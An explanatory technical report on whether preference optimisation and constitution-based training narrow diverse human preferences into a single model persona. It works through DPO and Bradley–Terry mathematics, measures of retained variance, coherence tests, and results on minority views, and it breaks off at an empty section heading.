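# Whether preference optimisation compresses diverse preferences into one persona

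## How preference data and constitutions shape a model

Developers turn a large language model into a chat assistant in stages. They first train a neural network to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers, and then on comparisons, each of which records that one answer to a question was preferred to another. This last stage, called preference optimisation, trains the model to give more probability to the preferred answers. The comparisons may come from many people with different politics, religions and tastes, or from written principles that differ between companies. Each training run nevertheless produces one model, and people who open a fresh conversation with it tend to meet the same character. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have not settled how much of the original variety survives.

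### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model can continue a sermon, a recipe or a forum argument about equally well. It has no settled way of answering a question and may respond with more questions, because lists of questions also appear on the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

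OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described a retrained version of GPT-3, and its recipe became the standard one. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a second set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Finally, OpenAI trained the model on these preferences. The contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, also called weights) to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

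Demonstrations give a model something to copy, and comparisons also show it what to avoid. People often find it easier to judge two answers than to write a good one, but they don't always judge alike. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, even after OpenAI had screened them for the job. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values at large.

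### One preference pair

Suppose a user writes that her sister wants to leave a secure job to open a bakery, and asks whether to encourage her. One response is to back the plan, since people regret the things they never tried. The other is to find out first how many months of rent her sister's savings would cover. A preference pair consists of the prompt, the two responses and a label marking the preferred one. Reasonable people would disagree about which response is better, depending on how they weigh boldness against security.

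The preference label may come from a paid annotator who has read both responses, or from an AI judge, a second language model with a written principle in its instructions, which costs far less. Often nobody compares the two responses at all. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) has a teacher model write an answer while following a constitution, and always labels that answer as preferred over the unmodified student model's own. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) labels some of its training pairs by model size alone, preferring the answer of a model with 32 billion parameters to that of a sibling with 0.6 billion. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes survey questions on which the majorities of two demographic groups disagree and pairs the two majority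 answers, which lets the researchers decide in advance what share of the pairs will favour each group.

Little of this history reaches the training algorithm. A label normally doesn't show who gave it or why, so a narrow majority can look the same as a unanimous decision.

### From scores to probabilities

Learning from pairs requires some rule that connects a preference to a quantity that training can adjust. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons and a close relative of the system that rates chess players from their results. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their scores:

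$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, two points 88%, and three points 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged.

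If 73 raters in 100 prefer the cautious advice about the bakery, the model places that advice one point above the other. The gap is the same whether all 100 raters were a little unsure or 73 firmly believed one thing and 27 another. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists such differences between annotators among the ways real preferences violate the model. Cycles are another violation. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

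### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the Bradley–Terry model to a language model without any separate scoring system. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed that training should minimise this quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

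- $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing responses to the prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the pairs in the dataset.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for its weights, which change as training goes on.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that does not change. It is usually the SFT model from which training starts.
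- $\beta$ is a positive number, chosen by the developer, that converts changes in probability into changes in score.

The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. Its logarithm, multiplied by $\beta$, serves as the Bradley–Terry score. The expression inside $\sigma$ is therefore the winner's score minus the loser's, and the loss falls as this gap grows. When training starts, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, the gap is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then raises the likelihood of winners and lowers that of losers, and the pairs that the current scores rank wrongly have the largest effect. Where raters disagree about a pair, training fits a single gap to their pooled votes.

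A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model for the same gap in preference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the setting that Maiya and colleagues used, a score gap of one point requires the odds of the winner against the loser to grow by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the reference model. At $\beta = 1$, the factor is 2.7. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so making each token of a 100-token winning answer about 10% likelier is enough to produce the larger factor.

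In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

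Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the goal of RLHF, which is to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the reference model. That problem has a known ideal solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving this for $r$ gives $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from the other, leaving the expression in the DPO loss, which still includes the reference model. If two responses have equal scores, the ideal solution keeps the odds the SFT model gave them. The trained model therefore keeps inclinations from pretraining and SFT unless the preference pairs counteract them.

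### Constitutions

A constitution, in this field, is a written list of traits or principles that developers use to generate or judge training responses. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the term in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm, by a process they describe as ad hoc, and used them in two ways.

One use of the principles was to produce examples for a model to imitate. In the paper's illustration, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. In the rewrite, the model calls the hack an invasion of privacy and advises against it. SFT on the original request and the rewritten answer trains a model to give the better answer straight away. The researchers did this for 182,831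 prompts, with four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each.

An AI judge also used the same principles to compare answers. A model wrote two answers to a prompt, and the judge chose between them according to one principle, such as picking the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 of these comparisons about harm, added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained a single preference model on both sets before starting reinforcement learning. They drew a principle anew for each AI comparison, so even with a single constitution, the model learned from a blend of principles.

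The judge's certainty also affected how the models behaved. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, and the models trained on them gave more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent led to better behaviour.

Constitutions have since become very different from one another. Maiya and colleagues wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each persona. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 runs to over 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). According to Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Claude's new constitution*, Claude still uses the document both to write responses in line with its values and to rank possible responses, and later versions of Claude can train on the results.

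### Persona and preference profile

A model's persona is the character it presents in conversation, seen as a set of dispositions that go together. It is like the character of a colleague who is dry, careful with money and blunt about bad news. After a month of hearing her advice, you can guess how she will respond to a question nobody has asked her before.

Suppose someone shows her several hundred pairs of cards, with honesty or tact on one pair and a safe pension or a year abroad on another, and works out a ranking from her choices. That ranking corresponds to a model's preference profile, which is its measured ranking or scores over a fixed set of traits, values or outcomes. A person's manner may not predict their ranking. The chatty, warm-hearted man at the next desk might sort the cards almost exactly as she does.

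An advantage of profiles is that researchers can compare them using ordinary statistics. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) scored the same 500 tasks under each of 16 personas. The profiles of two personas, Aura and a poet, had a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be perfect agreement), above the paper's 0.75 threshold for treating two personas as redundant.

Developers often train a persona directly. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of his textbook on post-training, Lambert describes character training as changing a model's weights to give it a stable base persona. He adds that, as of 2026, nobody knows the core trade-offs of changing a model this way.

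### The claim

This report examines the claim that preference optimisation gives models much the same persona and underlying preference profile, even when developers write quite different constitutions or train on the judgments of people who disagree deeply.

Preference training is meant to narrow a model's answers to some extent. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but not assert in half of its answers. But no fact settles whether the sister should open her bakery, or many of the disputes people have about religion and politics. On such questions, a user whose view was rejected in most comparisons gets advice based on other people's priorities, and the model gives it in the same helpful tone it uses for facts. Liu and colleagues warn that training which amplifies an imbalance in the data may leave some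 groups' opinions further under-represented. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) traces the problem to standard RLHF's assumption that all evaluators share one objective. When their views diverge, merging them into a single target pushes minority perspectives aside.

The question matters to people who write constitutions because it bears on how much their wording shapes a model. Lambert values published specifications because they let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developers intended, and he considers it a major unknown how much effort developers put into making models follow them. If two companies write deliberately different documents and get nearly interchangeable models, the differences in wording had little effect on the models. The assistant's character would then have come mostly from somewhere else, perhaps the base model or the teacher that wrote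 the preferred answers.

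## What it means to compress many preferences into one persona

Two companies that write deliberately different constitutions and get nearly interchangeable models are the plainest case of compression. Researchers also use the word, along with "collapse" and "convergence", for results that have little bearing on that case. Four claims often get run together:

- Single default: one model, trained on the judgments of people who disagree, gives one side's answer whenever the prompt specifies no perspective.
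- Compression: models trained on different constitutions, or on different groups' preferences, end up with similar preference profiles.
- Convergence: different starting models, trained on the same constitution, end up alike.
- Lost steerability: a model can no longer take a specified perspective when a user tells it to.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 600 would advise a user's sister to keep her job and 400 would tell her to open a bakery. If a model trained on all their judgments always recommends keeping the job, it has a single default. If it can still argue well for the bakery when a user asks for a bold friend's view, it is still steerable. Suppose researchers also train two fresh copies of the starting model, one on the judgments of the 600 alone and the other on those of the 400. If both copies recommend keeping the job about equally firmly, training has compressed the two groups'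 preferences.

Each claim needs its own experiment. Liu and colleagues test for a single default by varying the proportions of two groups' opinions in a model's training data. Testing for compression requires training several models from the same starting point on different data, whereas testing for convergence requires training models from different starting points on the same data. Steerability can be tested with only one model and a range of prompts.

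### Why convergence is not evidence of compression

Maiya and colleagues trained three starting models on each of their persona constitutions, and the average rank correlation between the three models' trait scores rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Each comparison is between models trained on the same constitution, such as the sarcastic one, which should make them alike if it works. The increase therefore doesn't show that character training makes models the same in general.

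The difference between convergence and compression is easier to see in a grid with a row for each starting model, a column for each constitution, and a number in each cell for how cautious the trained model is. If training makes every model follow its constitution perfectly, the numbers within each column are identical, and the columns differ as much as the constitutions do. This is full convergence with no compression. If training has no effect, each model stays as it was, so the numbers within each row are identical, which is full compression with no convergence. The two occur together only if every cell has roughly the same number.

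The 0.87 measures agreement down the columns, and the rows could still vary by any amount. It also doesn't show that the constitutions caused the agreement. All three models learned from answers by the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, whose own tendencies could also have made them more alike.

### The retained share

To say how much compression has occurred, we can compare the variety that went in with the variety that came out. Take one trait, and let $t_k$ be the score that constitution $k$ calls for and $m_k$ the score of the model trained on it. The retained share is the variance between the models divided by the variance between the targets:

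$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(m_1, \dots, m_K)}{\operatorname{Var}(t_1, \dots, t_K)}$$

$R$ is 0 if the models are identical, 1 if they differ as much as their constitutions do, and above 1 if they differ more.

Suppose three constitutions have target boldness scores of −0.8, 0 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the trained models score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The targets have a mean of 0 and squared deviations of 0.64, 0 and 0.64, so their variance is 0.427. The models have a mean of 0.4 and squared deviations of 0.01, 0 and 0.01, so their variance is 0.0067. The models' variance is therefore 1/64 of the targets' variance, or about 1.6%.

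The rank order is preserved, and even the ordinary correlation is 1, because the models' scores lie exactly on the line $m = 0.4 + t/8$. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would think that training had carried over the constitutions without loss, even though a user who switched between the three models might hardly notice a difference.

A model can also preserve the variance between groups but reverse their order. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, one of which chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that answers on behalf of each group swaps the two rates. It keeps all of the variance and gets the overall average right, but the correlation between its rates and the real ones is −1. Correlation measures whether the modelled groups come out in the right order, and the retained share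 of variance measures how far apart they are.

Neither measure detects a shift that affects every model. In the boldness example, the constitution written for strong caution produced a mildly bold model because all three scores moved towards 0.4. Detecting this kind of shift requires a third measure, such as the average distance between each model and its own target.

The variance also has to be measured across models, one trait at a time. Maiya and colleagues report that trait scores spread out much more after character training, but they measured the spread across about 150 traits within each model. A wider spread within a model means stronger preferences for and against particular traits, and all the models could acquire the same preferences.

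Published figures often use units other than variance. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, used a ratio of standard deviations to measure how much of the variety in human survey answers remains when models simulate the respondents. A ratio of 0.50 corresponds to a quarter of the variance. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, found that models trained on different countries' values kept 18% of the average distance between the countries. If every distance shrank evenly, that would be about 3% of the variance. The boldness example keeps 12.5% of the distance, so it is less extreme than 1.6% of the variance makes it sound.

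The targets and the models must also be measured on the same scale. If the judge rating the models avoids the ends of a scale that survey respondents used freely, $R$ will fall even if the models haven't changed.

### Coherence

Compression concerns the differences between models, while coherence concerns whether a single model's choices fit one ordering across topics, wordings and contexts. Researchers test for coherence by checking whether choices are transitive, whether they stay the same when the question changes form, and whether some of them predict the rest.

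A model's choices are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips.

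Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use a harder test. If a model prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of cities, isotopes, jokes and potential accident victims, and found violations too large for any single ranking with random noise to explain. Their calculation assumes that every item is equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between items, which can bring the rate of preferring A to C below 80% without any cycle. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, are therefore stronger evidence against a single ordering. Chawla and colleagues found some, including one in dilemmas about a runaway car, where GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive,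 the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

A model's choices may also be transitive within one question format but produce a different ranking in another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) embedded the same choices in tasks such as writing a Reddit post or a news article. Across five models and over 1.2 million decisions, changing the task shifted preferences far more than rewording the prompt did. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, in five question formats. The main analysis excluded three models that gave too few usable answers. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variance between models' profiles depended on the format, whereas simulated data with no format effect rarely exceeded 36.5%. A retained share calculated from one questionnaire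 may therefore not hold for another.

In the prediction test, researchers fit a ranking to some of a model's choices and use it to predict the rest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 94.4% for seven models choosing among religions, animals, countries and policies. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used statements that vary step by step, fitted 80% of the pairs and predicted the other 20%. It concluded that models are less coherent than earlier work had claimed. The difference in items probably explains some of the disagreement, because choices between items far apart in a ranking are easier to predict than choices between neighbours.

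Coherence and compression can each occur without the other. Suppose three constitutions rank honesty, loyalty and tact in different orders, and a developer trains one model on each:

| | Each model is coherent | Each model is incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| **Compressed** | All three models rank honesty first, loyalty second and tact third, in every wording. | All three prefer honesty to loyalty, loyalty to tact, and tact to honesty. |
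| **Not compressed** | Each model keeps the ranking in its own constitution. | The models differ from one another, and each one's choices change with the wording. |

We cannot infer from models' orderly preferences that those preferences came from their constitutions. A company could write a constitution and still train a very coherent model whose preference ordering has almost nothing to do with it.

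### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a model's outputs after post-training. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, describes answers that start to sound the same, and models that steer users towards rhyming poetry when they asked for something else. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, no longer helps much.

The loss of variety in wording shows up only across many outputs, so a casual user may miss it at first. It is also a poor guide to compression, because differently worded answers can agree in substance. When a user asked where to buy steroids, Maiya and colleagues' caring, sarcastic and poetic models all declined to help, in very different prose. Conversely, ten models might all begin by calling the bakery a big decision and then give ten different pieces of advice. Wu and Bodhwani similarly argue that neither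 the number of views in a single answer nor its range of vocabulary shows that a model has covered the positions people actually hold.

The steroid example also shows that compression depends on what goes into the profile. Those models would differ a lot if the profile listed traits such as playfulness and warmth, but very little if it listed requests they would refuse.

Ziaei tested whether more randomness could bring back a range of opinions. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature to 1 changed only 3.7% of the answers from the model that predicted people's responses most accurately, and the ratio of standard deviations rose from 0.50 to 0.51. Higher temperatures might have more effect, but between 0 and 1, the way the model selected tokens did not cause the narrow range of answers.

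### Hard cases

A model that gives the majority answer to every question has a single default by construction, but whether a set of such models is compressed depends on whether the majorities agree. If one model is trained on a country where 90% of people support a policy and another on a country where 70% do, both will endorse it, and the 20-point difference disappears. If support is 51% in one country and 49% in the other, the models will give opposite answers, so a two-point difference becomes a 100-point one and the retained share is far above 1.

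A model can score well on accuracy while ignoring differences between people. Ziaei asked models to predict how individual people in 12 countries had answered the World Values Survey. The best trained model was right 57.9% of the time. A rule that assigned everyone in a country the most common answer there would have been right 63.2% of the time, though it requires knowing that answer beforehand.

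Majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's preferences are consistent. For example, three equal groups of people might rank three values differently. The first group ranks honesty above loyalty above tact, the second loyalty above tact above honesty, and the third tact above honesty above loyalty. Two thirds of these people prefer honesty to loyalty, two thirds prefer loyalty to tact, and two thirds prefer tact to honesty. A model that learned all three majority preferences from their training data would have circular preferences.

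Chawla and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the cycles they found, and that a model can contain several orderings, each consistent. In their analysis of the accident dilemmas, describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices took the equivalent of nearly five orderings. Gemma 4 31B's took only one, but about three on jokes. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gives this idea less support, because a single ranking described the choices better than a mixture of rankings did, even though no model tested fitted a transitive pattern in all 12 sets of moral dilemmas.

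Even when every evaluator finds two responses acceptable, majority training can discard one of them by picking a single winner. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) calls this replacement of a set of valid answers with one winner "preference-validity compression". It concerns the answers one model gives to one prompt, so it could happen within each of several models even if they differ from one another as much as their constitutions do.

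A model that has one default but can voice any view on request has kept its steerability. This doesn't fully make up for having a single default, because the user who asks about her sister's bakery without naming a perspective will still get that default. To count as steerable, the model also has to voice the requested view accurately, rather than just change its answer.

Ziaei's simulations show how hard this can be. Each prompt described a respondent in about 60 words, covering age, religion, trust in others and broad values. For 660 Nigerians, the most accurate model's answers had 11% of the standard deviation of the real answers. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, it answered "never" for all 1,544 people in 11 countries. Kenyans' real answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

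Some narrowing is inevitable here, because people who fit the same description still disagree. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser would keep about 31% of the standard deviation on average. The model kept less than that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it missed differences that the descriptions supported.

Preference optimisation was only partly responsible for the loss of variation. The base model's answers varied more than people's did, with a model-to-human ratio of 1.22. SFT lowered the ratio to 0.59, and the DPO stage that followed raised it slightly, to 0.64. Further DPO on the survey itself then lowered it to 0.50.

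A model that fails to express a group's views when prompted with a short description may still be able to express them. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, gave chat models worked examples of a group's opinions. They had no human labels, so they searched for the set of answers that best predicted one another according to a base model. These examples made the chat model much better at predicting what members of the group thought, and worked about as well as examples with real survey answers. With equally accurate but less coherent examples, the model scored about eight percentage points lower on two opinion surveys. Researchers therefore need to try more than one way of asking for a perspective before concluding that training has removed it.

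A model whose answers are mostly noise can look compressed without being so. Chawla and colleagues allow for random choices with a simple formula. With probability $\alpha$ the model flips a coin, and otherwise it follows its scores $\theta$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Suppose one model prefers honesty to tact 88% of the time and another does so 12% of the time. If both then answer 80% of questions by coin flip, the figures become 57.6% and 42.4%. The variance between the models falls to 4% of its original value, although they disagree as much as before on the questions they don't answer at random.

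Noise can also create variety. Ziaei sent 5% of the questions to a weaker model that was right only 39% of the time, and the ratio of standard deviations rose from 0.51 to 0.62. Some of that extra spread presumably came from mistakes. Small samples have a similar effect, because each model's score will be slightly too high or too low by chance. In the boldness example, three identical models could score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 if the standard error were 0.1.

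## Why pooled preferences can favour one side

The theoretical case for compression starts from the training objective. It has five premises:

1. People who disagree vote on the same responses, and the developer pools their votes without recording who cast them.
2. Training gives each response a single score, so a split vote becomes a single gap between two scores.
3. When β is below 1, the ideal solution favours the winning response by more than the vote did.
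4. Real training gets close enough to the ideal solution for this to matter.
5. The winning answers to many different questions add up to one coherent character.

If the first four premises hold, a model has a single default. Concluding that this default is a persona also requires the last premise, which does not follow from the mathematics of DPO.

### From a 60% vote to a 98% answer

Take the 1,000 people from the bakery example, 600 of whom would advise the sister to keep her job. Suppose that a model has only two possible responses, "keep the job" and "open the bakery", and that the reference model gives each of them half the time. The Bradley–Terry model turns the pooled vote into a gap between scores:

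$$\sigma(r_{\text{keep}} - r_{\text{open}}) = 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_{\text{keep}} - r_{\text{open}} = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405$$

The ideal solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The two reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{keep})}{\pi^*(\text{open})} = \exp\!\left(\frac{0.405}{\beta}\right) = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

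At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model recommends the job 60% of the time, as the voters did. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes 0.1 as a common default.

| Pooled vote | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% to 49% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% to 40% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% to 30% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

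With SFT, by contrast, a perfectly trained model samples the two answers in the same proportions as its examples. If 60% of the examples recommend the job, the loss is $-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that advice. This loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$.

The SFT model's most likely answer is still to keep the job. At temperature 0, the SFT model and the DPO model would both give that advice every time. A researcher who records only the top answer will therefore find the same default in both models and can't attribute it to DPO.

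Real models can produce an enormous number of texts, but the same formula applies to groups of responses. If all responses advising the sister to keep her job share one score, and all those encouraging her to leave share another, the odds between the two groups change by the same factor of 58.

### The reference model's share of the blame

The even split in the reference model was a simplifying assumption. If the reference model instead recommends the job only 10% of the time, the 60% vote raises that to 14% at β = 1 and to 87% at β = 0.1. A large β therefore preserves whatever the reference model already favoured, whether or not that is the minority's view.

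In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme outcome, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. A small β or a lopsided reference model can cause it. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, no finite score can raise that probability, however many voters prefer the response.

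Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided reference models are by sampling pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while a reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because longer texts are less probable. If so, the imbalance is weak evidence about opinions, since a long case for keeping the job could be millions of times less probable than a short one that gives the same advice.

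They also worked out which function $R$ of a response's probability, added to its score during training, would make a model reproduce the vote. The ideal model matches the preferences in the scores only if $R(\pi) = -\log \pi$, apart from terms that don't affect the solution. This function rewards varied answers. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution of responses and that training finds the best one. RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the reference model meets the condition only when the penalty's weight β is 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability.

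No useful language model does that, since most strings of tokens are gibberish. When the researchers trained OPT-1.3B with the pure matching penalty, its perplexity (how improbable its text is per token) was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. They then applied the matching penalty only to responses that the reference model found reasonably likely. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, compared with standard RLHF. Much of the mismatch remained, and because the target was a reward model's preferences, the experiment didn't test whether the method restores the views of real groups of people.

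### Training on answers that people wrote

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, tested a related prediction using only answers that people had written and voted on, from Reddit and StackExchange. If a reference model already answers as people do, any preference for some of their answers over others will pull the ideal solution away from the human distribution. The authors call this distance the Turing-test gap. Preference training could bring a less human-like model closer, but only if the preference scores corrected exactly what the reference model got wrong. Yuan, Lin and colleagues found no consistent evidence of this correction in three preference datasets.

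They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of the two sources. One version of each model learned equally from all the answers to a question, while others gave more weight to either the popular or the unpopular answers. In all four combinations of model and source, the versions with the strongest weighting in either direction gave less probability to unseen human answers than the equally weighted version did.

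Yuan and colleagues then shuffled the popularity weights at random among the answers to each question. All 40 of these control runs reduced the probability of unseen human answers at least as much as the real weights had. This drop therefore came from weighting answers unequally, while people's preferences determined which answers became more likely.

DPO had a similar effect. When the researchers first fitted a model to the human answers and then applied DPO, the model's answers moved away from the human ones in all four combinations. When they applied DPO directly to the original chat models, the answers moved closer to the human ones in three of the four combinations, presumably because the pairs also showed those models how people write.

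The results support the idea that preference training narrows the range of answers, even when the data contains no AI-written text. They concern how people answer questions online, including how long their answers are, so they don't measure how many moral or political positions a model lost. Because the study compared each model with people, we can't tell from it whether models trained on different groups' preferences would become alike.

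### Training that stops early

One reply to the 98% figure is that developers stop training long before a model reaches the ideal solution. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias but point out that training still pushes the model toward a biased target.

The model also doesn't have to move far. In the bakery example at β = 0.1, the logarithm of the odds has to rise from 0 to 4.05. The model reaches the voters' 60% after a tenth of that rise, 73% after a quarter and 88% after half. For a 100-token answer, making each token about 4% more likely is enough for the full rise. Early stopping would leave the model at 60% only if training stopped very early or happened to stop at the right point.

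Small datasets can make the model favour one side more strongly. If only one person votes on a pair, the vote is unanimous, so widening the gap between the two responses always lowers the DPO loss. The gap stays near its pooled value only if the model also trains on similar prompts where other people voted the other way. Researchers can study how far the gap widens in actual training runs by mixing conflicting opinions in known proportions.

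### When a mild majority outvotes a passionate minority

A vote records which answer someone preferred and only hints at how much they cared. Suppose that 112 of the 1,000 people would get a benefit of 1 from the bakery advice and nothing from the alternative. The other 888 would get a benefit of just 0.05 from the advice to keep the job, and nothing from the bakery. Let each person vote according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a number $s$ sets how sharply they choose:

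$$p(\text{person prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(s\,[u(y_1) - u(y_2)]\big)$$

Here $u$ is the benefit to that person. With $s = 5$, the 112 enthusiasts vote for the bakery 99% of the time, and the others vote for the job 56% of the time. The pooled vote is a tie, although the bakery advice gives about 2.5 times as much benefit on average. If the majority cared slightly more, the job advice would win.

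Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this effect to prove a limit on every training method. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit its model delivers, in the worst case. Even with unlimited voters, if each one compares a single pair and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

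$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $s = 5$. Their analysis takes one prompt at a time and assumes benefits between 0 and 1.

RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have a higher worst-case distortion, which can grow exponentially with $s$ when training has to keep the model close to its reference. The proof relies on a case that is nearly the opposite of a majority overriding a minority, so it doesn't show that majorities do this.

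Here is a version with the bakery and $s = 10$. For 999 people, "keep the job" has a benefit of 1, "start at weekends" 0.1 and "resign tomorrow" 0. For one other person, "resign tomorrow" has a benefit of 1 and the other two have none. Suppose that 99.9% of the answers sampled for comparison say to keep the job. Both alternatives lose almost every time, but "resign tomorrow" scores higher than "start at weekends" because that one person's preference makes it win slightly more often. If the reference model almost never says to keep the job, and training can't move it far, its answer will almost always be one of the other two. The trained model then advises the sister to resign tomorrow, which has about a hundredth of the average benefit of starting at weekends and suits only one person in 1,000.

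The exponential loss occurs only when the answers people compared are very different from those the reference model gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the loss. They also analysed a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores. When the compared answers come from the reference model itself, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to $s$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

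Low distortion doesn't protect minorities either. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a pooled vote, and Gölz and colleagues found that it has the lowest possible distortion. Yet with two answers, a 60/40 vote and no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, it gives the majority's answer every time.

### How the other answers change the winner

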